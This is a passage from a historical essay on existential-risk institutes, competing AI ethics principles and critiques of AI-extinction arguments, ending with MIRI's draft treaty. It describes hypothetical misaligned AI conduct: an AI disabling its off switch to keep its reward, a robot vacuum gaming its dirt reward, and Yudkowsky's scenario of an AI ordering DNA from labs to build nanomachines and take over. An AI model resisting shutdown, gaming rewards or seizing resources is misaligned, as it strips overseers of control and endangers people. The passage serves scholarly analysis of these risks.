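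Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2004. Hughes welcomed technologies that would enhance human abilities, but wanted democratic governments to make them safe and share them fairly. In his 2007 essay on apocalyptic technologies, he rejected Joy's call for relinquishment and proposed a global system of regulation, which he compared to the control of nuclear and biological weapons. His proposal addressed enforcement more directly than Lifeboat's shields did, but it would have required rival states to accept inspectors in their laboratories, and Hughes acknowledged the political obstacles were large.

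In 2005 Bostrom became the first director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its philosophers and scientists studied risks to human survival but did not try to write rules. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the institute's website for a 2008 conference, describes the subject as one of four linked research programmes. Drexler later joined the staff. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024.

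The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped to create Skype, founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Rees had written in 2003 that civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving the century. The centre studied biological and environmental dangers as well as AI, and brought in specialists from those fields. Because Rees was a former president of the Royal Society, the centre could get a hearing from officials who would have ignored a small group of futurists.

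These bodies shared people and money as well as ideas. Bostrom helped found two of them, and Tallinn also gave money to the Singularity Institute. In November 2008 Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute opened a conference in California. According to IEET, it sponsored the conference with the Lifeboat Foundation and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Agreement about a danger among such closely connected groups was weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reached the same opinion separately.

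### AI and nanotechnology in the 2008 book

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in July 2008. According to the Oxford Martin School's notice of the book (2008), 25 experts covered subjects from natural catastrophes to totalitarianism. Phoenix and Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote the chapter on nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky wrote the one on AI.

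Phoenix and Treder set nanomaterials aside because they did not expect these to cause a global catastrophe. As in their earlier work, they thought the danger of molecular manufacturing lay in what people would do with it, above all in war. Yudkowsky thought AI was dangerous because of the machine's own goals. He argued that an AI could kill people without liking or hating them, because their bodies contain atoms it could use for something else.

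Yudkowsky also tried to show how slow progress in AI might suddenly become fast. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a nuclear reactor by stacking uranium and graphite. As long as each neutron led to slightly less than one more, the reaction died out. When the figure reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky argued that an AI's ability to improve itself might have a similar threshold. The comparison shows that a small improvement can have an enormous effect. But Fermi had measured how neutrons multiply before his team finished the reactor, and nobody had made a similar measurement for AI.

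The chapters also differed about who should act. Phoenix and Treder thought the problem needed international cooperation. Yudkowsky sorted policies by how many people had to cooperate. Relinquishment required everyone, most regulation required a majority, and selective support required a single capable group. He still preferred selective support, which leaves the rest of humanity dependent on that group's judgement.

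Nanotechnology appears in Yudkowsky's chapter too, as something a superintelligence might use. He imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and persuades somebody to mix the proteins they send back. The proteins then assemble into the first crude nanomachines. AI programs have since become good at predicting how proteins fold, but nobody has built an assembler this way. Later writing on existential risk often treated molecular manufacturing in the same way, as a tool an AI might use. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the risk from AI at one in ten and gave nanotechnology no separate figure.

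### The survey at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute held its conference at Oxford's business school from 17 to 20 July 2008. According to the Oxford Martin School's conference page, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the event brought together scholars from many disciplines, and its topics ranged from nuclear terrorism to supernovae. The organisers gave participants an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers, which include the following.

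| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

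The participants rated AI and nanotechnology weapons as equally likely to cause extinction, but they seem to have pictured the two disasters differently. For AI, the median estimate was 5 per cent for a billion deaths and 5 per cent for extinction, which suggests that many thought a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. For nanotechnology weapons, the medians were 10 per cent and 5 per cent. The median for extinction through a nanotechnology accident was only 0.5 per cent, so the participants evidently agreed with Drexler and Phoenix that accidents were less of a danger than weapons.

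These results are weak evidence of the real chances. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take them "with a grain of salt", and did not report how many people had answered or what their fields were. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes probably think catastrophes more likely than most people do. Respondents who specialised in pandemics had no special knowledge of nanotechnology, and even specialists in either technology had no past cases to count.

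Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although they suspected that some meant zero, and this may also have raised the figures. For example, if ten of 30 respondents left the AI question blank because they thought the danger was imaginary, counting those ten as zeros would move the median to between the fifth and sixth lowest of the 20 written answers, which could be far below 5 per cent. Naming each danger separately also makes people give more weight to all of them, a bias the two researchers mentioned.

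### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, thought people should not discuss the ethics of such distant possibilities in this way at all. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is mainly about human enhancement, but it also takes examples from molecular manufacturing and AI. A typical argument, which Nordmann attributed to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, is that *if* molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, *then* we must prepare for an age of global abundance. The writer moves from a possibility to a duty and stops asking whether the "if" is true.

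He compared it with the debate on global warming, in which people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than going straight to the ethics of living under water.

Nordmann also complained that writers shifted the burden of proof. Bostrom had argued in 2006 that it was at least as unwarranted to assume that AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann likened this to the tactics of creationists, who ask for equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. He added that technologists often assume engineers can build anything that breaks no law of nature. The burden-of-proof charge is partly unfair to Bostrom, who had asked people only to consider the possibility. Doing so requires few resources, unlike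 planning a world administration for it.

Nordmann's best-known objection is that ethical concern is "a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures". Richard Jones, reporting the argument approvingly in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, said that worrying about something that may never happen takes attention away from other problems. Nordmann wanted ethicists to look instead at tracking chips, new materials, and electrodes in the brain that were already changing patients' moods. He accepted that philosophers could use imaginary cases, such as immortality or molecular manufacturing, to explore what people value, provided nobody mistook the exercise for a forecast.

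One of Nordmann's own examples shows how hard it is to tell which futures are incredible. A workshop had noted that brain implants and similar devices let paralysed patients transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later. It suggested that at this rate the devices might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann considered this a misuse of Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let people who could not speak intelligibly produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation, so the forecast was too optimistic but not absurd. Nordmann was right that the devices would not read thoughts, since they decode the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat.

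### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, answered Nordmann in the same journal in 2008. She argued that the concern about speculation was a distraction, and that ethicists should focus on whatever would do the most good, which could be a present problem or a remote one. She also argued that excluding speculative cases would leave scientists without ethical guidance just when they were choosing what to develop, and rule out some of the most important questions in ethics.

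Roache pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already takes unlikely disasters into account if they are severe enough. Suppose that one hazard will certainly kill 100 people and another has one chance in 1,000 of killing a million. The second kills 1,000 people on average, so it deserves more attention, but a rule that excluded everything improbable would ignore it.

However, the calculation needs a probability, and Nordmann complained that nobody had a sound one. If the chance in the second case is one in 100,000 instead, the average falls to ten deaths and the order of the two cases reverses. Roache had the stronger argument on principle, but Nordmann's insistence on examining the "if" remains good advice, because disagreement about a probability that nobody can measure can decide the result.

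Others defended speculation for reasons that don't depend on how likely the imagined technology is. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* drew on the history of environmental ethics to argue that imagining future technology can reveal values that people would otherwise overlook and raise questions that nobody has yet asked. Nordmann allowed philosophers a similar use of speculation. This argument supports discussing nanofactories, but not spending public money to prepare for them.

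Nordmann's test would have given different results for the two technologies over the following years. Molecular manufacturing remained remote, so people who ignored it lost little. Ignoring AI on the same grounds looks much worse, since companies now say they expect to build a machine with general human abilities. In 2007 neither side could have known this from the form of the argument, without evidence about each field.

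### Gebru and Torres on the movements behind the institutes

By the 2020s, critics had moved from accusing these institutes of wasting attention to objecting to their motives. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Torres had been a visiting scholar at the Cambridge centre in 2019.

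"TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human limits. Rationalism here means an online community that grew up largely around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists hold that improving the far future is among the most important ways to do good. Bostrom and the circle around the Singularity Institute had links to most of these movements.

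Gebru and Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least human ability across most tasks, to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices persist in the movement to build AGI. They said that companies pursuing AGI harm marginalised people and concentrate power, and use the language of "safety" to avoid being held responsible. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which takes up the argument, adds that fear of an apocalypse has driven members of the movement to try to develop AGI first. The Singularity Institute's 2001 plan fits that description.

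Bostrom's 2002 paper gives some support to the historical claim. Among the ways that humanity might fail to develop, he listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that intelligent people might have fewer children until the species became less intelligent. In the same passage he noted that measured IQ had been rising, and that evolution was far too slow to matter before other changes overtook it. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996. These facts are relevant to whether people should trust his judgement about what makes a future desirable.

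They are less relevant to whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. An argument can be sound even if the people who made it had bad motives, and Turing and Good had made versions of this argument before most of the seven movements existed. Joy, who shared the fear, wanted to stop the research. In 2023, when the acronym was already circulating, Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied that it lumped opponents together as a conspiracy theory does and overlooked left-wing enthusiasts for technology. The IEET had itself called for regulation and fair access.

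People in these movements disagree fiercely, above all about whether to build AGI quickly, slowly or not at all. Torres replies that this matters less than it seems. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that accelerationists, who want the fastest possible progress, and effective altruists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". But someone who wants AGI next year and someone who wants it in a century, after a long halt, would support opposite laws.

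In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an "undefined" system such as AGI for safety. This is the most useful part of their criticism, and it does not depend on eugenics. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is for and what counts as a mistake. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody should build AGI, and they urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2001 when he denied that an inspector could verify an AI's intentions, but he concluded that the best researchers should build it.

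Cremer and Kemp (2024), who had worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, made a related complaint in *Democratising Risk*, without the genealogy. They objected that the field measured existential risk by the loss of an imagined future, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist values that most people do not share. They found this undemocratic in a field whose members claim to speak for humanity, and noted that it suited the interests of elites who were contributing to the risks. The calculation with 10¹⁶ future lives is an example. Someone who only wants living people not to die has enough reason to worry about extinction, but would set different priorities and accept fewer sacrifices for the far future.

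### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Nordmann's point about scarce attention came up again after companies released capable chatbots in late 2022 and some AI researchers called for a pause in 2023. Critics said that warnings of extinction drew attention away from biased software, false information and lost jobs. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports these critics' suspicion that wealthy people worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would reach them. The editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

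*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues, much as Roache had, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument doesn't settle whether talking about the disaster makes people neglect other harms. Researchers can test that, unlike the chance of extinction.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings that AI threatens humanity draw attention away from its present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read no headlines. The other participants each read five news headlines with short introductions, all about AI as a threat to humanity, all about its present harms or all about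 its benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. But participants in every group of the third study still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely.

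The extinction headlines had an inconsistent effect on concern about present harms. In the first study, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the rating of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Critics had predicted a drop, but this one just missed the usual standard of significance after a correction for the large number of tests. The third and largest study found a rise of 0.11 points, small enough to be due to chance. The paper's title therefore claims more than its results support, since they show no consistent distraction but do not rule out a small one.

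Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could rate them all highly, whereas a regulator with few inspectors has to choose where to send them. They answered soon after reading five headlines, which is much less exposure than years of news coverage. The control group had probably seen many warnings about extinction before the experiment. Hoes was careful about the conclusion, and told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

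The critics worried mainly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument, applied to individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Finding out would mean comparing budgets and legislative agendas over several years, which is difficult because money for both kinds of work can grow at the same time. The existential-risk institutes may even have attracted donors who would never have paid for research on biased software, in which case they took no money away from that research.

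## Ethical principles for AI multiply: 2008 to 2022

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional association of AI researchers, began a study of where the technology might lead. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up a panel of 25 people, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent computers, and to consider whether guidelines for research would be useful. The brief mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity.

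### Why the AAAI panel was sceptical

After several months of discussion by email and telephone, most of the panel met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs chose the site partly to recall the biologists' meeting of 1975. However, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), their interim report, stressed that AI researchers did not face the urgency the biologists had faced. The field had advanced gradually, and its researchers called the pace somewhat disappointing.

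The report described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Panel members thought futurists, science-fiction writers and the public dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary problems of putting AI to use. They wanted scientists to tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why researchers felt comfortable, but the interim report did not explain this comfort in detail. Its main evidence was that past progress had been slow, which is weak evidence against Good and Vinge because they had expected progress to speed up suddenly.

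The panel's members still agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. They also discussed more immediate problems, for which they proposed research but no rules. These problems included malicious software that learns about its victims, legal liability for a machine's decisions, and machines that appear to have feelings they lack.

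### The Puerto Rico conference of 2015

Within six years, Selman reported that many researchers had changed their minds. He was speaking at a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both the institute and the Cambridge centre, helped to pay for the meeting.

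The organisers took care to attract people who built AI. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists among the scientific committee's members Horvitz, Selman, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission. Economists and lawyers discussed jobs and self-driving cars. Bostrom, Vinge and Yudkowsky appeared on the same programme as Selman in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Neil Jacobstein, who had led the revisions of the Foresight Guidelines, also attended.

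In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk, Selman gave his reasons for the change. Machines were at last beginning to see and hear. This supplied the information that older planning and reasoning methods had taken for granted, so those methods became useful in the real world. The advance came from neural networks, an idea from the 1980s that needed far more data and computing power than researchers had then. Many had abandoned it, and Selman noted that nobody had predicted its success. The 2009 panel had relied on the field's slow pace, which changed unexpectedly within five years.

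Few participants thought that superhuman AI was close. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Cambridge centre, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that most experts thought even human-level AI was decades, possibly centuries, away. He thought researchers would need that time.

There was also no agreement about what to do. Selman pointed out that the biologists of 1975 could reduce their risks by containing experiments and banning a few. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but ordinary products would use the same face recognition and navigation as the drones, so the underlying technology was much harder to restrict. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on behaviour or a separate program that monitors the main one.

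### An open letter that most researchers could sign

The conference led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It recommended more research on making AI reliable and useful to society, and said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". More than 11,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading researchers on neural networks. The letter mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence, so signing it was not evidence of fearing either.

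The longer-term concerns were in an accompanying article of the same name. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) divided the technical work into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure that those requirements are the right ones. Security protects the system from outsiders, and control lets people correct it after it has started. Validity fails, for example, if designers reward a robot vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it collects, because it can do best by emptying its container onto the floor and collecting the same dirt again.

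The article also discussed Yudkowsky's problem of an AI that resists changes to its goals, and cited work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being corrected or switched off. Russell and his colleagues argued that such research was worth funding even if human-level AI was unlikely, as long as the chance was not negligible. They compared it to insuring a house against fire. This is a good argument for a modest research budget, but it does not justify burdensome restrictions, because that case would depend much more on how large the chance is.

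Almost immediately afterwards, the Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference, was giving $10 million for a research programme.

### How the Asilomar principles were chosen

The institute held its next conference at Asilomar in January 2017 and used it to write principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the method. The organisers collected proposals from earlier reports on AI, merged those that overlapped and sent the draft to participants for comment. At the conference, small groups revised the updated draft and sometimes produced competing versions of a principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone there on each version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

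The threshold applied to each principle separately, so fewer than 90 per cent of participants may have agreed with the whole list. If exactly 90 per cent had supported each principle, and objections to different principles had been unrelated, only about 9 per cent (0.9²³) would have supported all 23. The true share was probably much higher, because some principles had more support and the same people may have objected to several. The threshold also favoured wording open to different interpretations.

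The principle on capability, for example, says that, as there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who signed the principles, welcomed this one because he thought safety researchers should prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also signed. He agreed with the words but disliked what they seemed to imply, that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI.

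### Arms races, self-improvement and superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) begins with research and then covers values such as privacy, human control and shared prosperity. Two principles concern races. Under principle 5, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and under principle 18, states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Neither rules out a race to build the most capable AI if the competitors maintain their safety standards.

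The last five principles deal with the longer term. Besides the one on capability, they call for planning in proportion to AI's importance and its catastrophic or existential risks. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves repeatedly in a way that could lead to rapid growth. It covers both Foresight's fear of replicators and the Singularity Institute's fear of a hard takeoff, but includes neither Foresight's artificial fuels nor Yudkowsky's counter. It also leaves a gap, because a company could use an AI to write most of the code for that AI's successor and maintain that nobody had designed the AI to improve itself.

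Principle 23 allows the development of superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity, not one state or organisation. Hibbard had complained in 2003 that the owners of powerful AIs would choose the AIs' values. Principle 23 forbids selfish choices, but does not specify who should decide which ideals are widely shared. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) argued that the transparency principles were much too narrow because they covered only harm that AI had already caused and the use of AI in court decisions. He expected many actions of advanced AI to be too subtle for people to notice, and wanted developers to disclose what their systems were for and how they worked.

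More than 5,700 people have signed the Asilomar AI Principles. Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that California unanimously adopted "legislation" supporting them. The measure was a resolution that expressed the legislature's approval but imposed no requirements.

### Governments write their own principles

Governments then agreed on principles through two international bodies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI in May 2019. Its 36 members and six other countries supported it, and a month later the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles drawn from it. In November 2021, all 193 member states of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) adopted that organisation's own recommendation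 on AI. The United States was not a member at the time.

| | Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | OECD recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | UNESCO recommendation (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Researchers and others at a private conference | Governments, with advice from an expert group | Governments, working from an expert group's draft |
| Who should follow it | Mainly AI researchers and developers | Governments, and organisations that build or use AI | Mainly governments, but also companies and researchers |
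| Content | 23 principles on research, values and the longer term | Five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy | Four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy |
| Dangers of advanced AI | Self-improvement, superintelligence and existential risk | Since 2024, a way to override, repair or safely shut down harmful systems | Human oversight, with no life-and-death decisions left to machines |
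| Enforcement | None | Not legally binding; the OECD monitors national policies | Not legally binding; states report on their progress |

UNESCO's text is the most specific about what governments should not do. It says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China, which runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems, adopted the text, so adopting it did not require a change in practice. UNESCO also recommends that governments assess the ethical impact of AI systems, and it has developed a questionnaire to help them find gaps in their laws and institutions.

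The OECD's text has had a clearer effect on law. The European Union based its AI Act's definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's, so part of a voluntary document now helps determine which products a binding law covers. A shared definition is useful to governments that trade with one another, whatever they think about ethics. In 2024 the OECD also responded to chatbots and image generators by adding concerns about false information to its text. Neither organisation adopted anything like the Asilomar principles on superintelligence.

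### Eighty-four documents

By 2019 there were so many sets of principles that researchers had begun to study them as a group. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents, 88 per cent of them published after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain had produced 34 between them, while no African or South American country had produced one of its own. The collection includes the Asilomar principles but nothing from the Singularity Institute.

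The researchers grouped the contents under eleven themes. No theme appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Only 14 documents discussed sustainability, and only six discussed solidarity. The harms described were usually discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. As in nanotechnology, most rule-writers had turned their attention to products already in use. Control of a superintelligence was not among the eleven themes.

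These figures measure how often a subject comes up, and they overstate the agreement. "Transparency" could mean publishing source code, explaining a decision in plain language or telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Data-protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, and companies technical solutions. Companies also mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. Some aims conflict. For example, a developer who wants more varied data to reduce bias may need personal information that people would rather withhold. Jobin and colleagues found no clear answer to which principle should come first in such a case or who should enforce it.

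*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) analysed 22 major guidelines and found a similar pattern. According to a summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), privacy and fairness each appeared in 82 per cent of them, but only one document included notes on how to apply its principles technically, and those were few and limited.

### What medicine has that AI lacks

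Many of the principles resemble those of medical ethics, which have influenced how doctors behave. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that the resemblance is misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

One difference is that doctors and patients share an aim: both want the patient to get better. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. A company that sells software for setting insurance premiums has no such duty to the people whose premiums it affects. Its managers answer to shareholders, and its customers may want something that harms those people.

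Medicine also has a long professional history. Its codes became more detailed, often after failures. Nazi experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated, led to a 1974 law on research. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition. They may never meet the people their decisions harm, and may be unable to trace a harm to one person's decision.

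Hospitals have established ways of turning principles into daily practice, including ethics committees, which consider difficult cases and build up precedents. Mittelstadt thought that AI's principles left this work to individual developers, who had to decide what "fair" or "dignity" required. People can honestly disagree about what such words mean, so agreeing to use them may only postpone the dispute.

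Finally, medicine has legal and professional ways to hold people accountable. A doctor can lose their licence for serious misconduct, but nobody needs a licence to build an AI system. Mittelstadt warned that companies' promises to regulate themselves could do harm by giving politicians a reason not to pass laws.

Mittelstadt acknowledged that medical codes had not prevented all misconduct and that doctors face commercial pressure too, so his comparison does not prove that a licence or a legal duty would make AI developers behave well. But it explains why copying medicine's principles without its institutions was unlikely to work. None of the bodies that wrote the Asilomar, OECD and UNESCO principles had the kind of power over companies that the NIH had over the laboratories it funded.

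### Does a code change what people do?

In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics changes the decisions people make. They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the two largest professional associations in computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers about 11 invented situations, which involved matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with a customer. They told some participants to consider the code, gave a control group no such instruction, and found no effect on the answers.

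The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the researchers split the 168 participants evenly and half the control group chose the more ethical answer to a question, only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more between the groups would have been statistically significant. Some participants may also have known the code already. Reading a page before answering a questionnaire is different from working for years in a firm that trains its staff in a code and dismisses those who break it. The result is strongest as evidence against publishing principles and doing little else.

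In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary AI commitments to the White House, using only information the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was little more than 50 per cent. The average was only 17 per cent for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Some companies may have kept their security measures secret, so a low score does not prove that they had none, but it does mean that outsiders could not tell whether they had kept the promise.

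Employee protests against Google's work for the American military led the company to promise in its 2018 principles not to design AI for weapons. Google removed that promise in February 2025. Mittelstadt had cited the protests as a reason for hope, but warned that fear for its reputation restrains a company only while the public is paying attention.

In 2017, the Asilomar principles warned about an arms race in autonomous weapons. States have not yet agreed on a treaty to prevent one. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to start negotiating a treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute.

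## Calls to halt advanced AI, and the first organisations' change of course: 2013 to 2026

The Singularity Institute had set out to build a Friendly AI before anyone built a dangerous one. In January 2013, after selling its name and annual conference to Singularity University, it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2024, MIRI announced that its first priority was public communication and policy, to get governments to stop everyone from building such an AI.

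### The off switch and other unsolved problems

By the time it changed its name, the institute had stopped trying to write a seed AI itself. Its researchers thought nobody understood, even in theory, how a very capable machine could reliably pursue the goals its makers intended. They hoped to work this out mathematically before anyone needed the answer.

In 2015 Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director that year, published a paper with Yudkowsky and two colleagues on a problem from *Creating Friendly AI*: an AI has a reason to stop people from changing its goals. An AI that expects 100 points for finishing its task and none if somebody presses its off switch does better by disabling the switch. If the programmers also award it 100 points for being off, it scores the same whether or not anyone presses the switch, but it has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into the machines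 it designs. If they award 101 points for being off, it will try to get itself switched off. The four researchers examined more careful versions of this idea and found none that fully worked.

MIRI researchers also studied how an AI could trust a successor more capable than itself, and how it should assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. In 2016 MIRI published a general method for assigning those probabilities, but it needs far too much computation to be practical. Meanwhile, companies were making rapid progress with neural networks, which acquire their behaviour in training. Even a perfect formula for an AI's goals would have been of limited help, because programmers don't write a neural network's goals into its code.

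MIRI began a second line of research in 2017 and kept most of it secret. At the end of 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected Friendliness to be a small part of the work, but in June 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect that the first superintelligence would kill everyone. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

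### MIRI turns to politics

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the institute as increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match human intentions) in time, but somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to "hit the brakes" for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) said the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

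This was unfamiliar work for mathematicians. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could switch to politics. MIRI hired new people for much of the work. A MIRI employee, replying to a question from Effective Altruism Forum user Roko, said that MIRI now had a communications team and a technical governance team, and did much less alignment research than before.

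Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argued that training produces machines with goals that nobody chose or can inspect. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep people alive and would win any conflict with them. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence to learn from it.

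Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that much of this depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book hardly defends. The philosopher William MacAskill thought that an imperfectly aligned AI would not necessarily want to take over, and that developers could learn from each system before building a slightly better one. These objections are strong if weak and powerful systems fail in similar ways. Yudkowsky and Soares think they do not, because only a powerful system that wanted to escape its makers' control could do so. Nobody can settle this by experiment without building such a system.

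### A treaty with numbers in it

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and would initially be the only members of its executive council. A technical body under the council would run the system from day to day.

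The treaty would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The treaty measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a processor designed for AI.

| Limit in the draft | Level | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ operations | Nobody may use more than this to train a new model |
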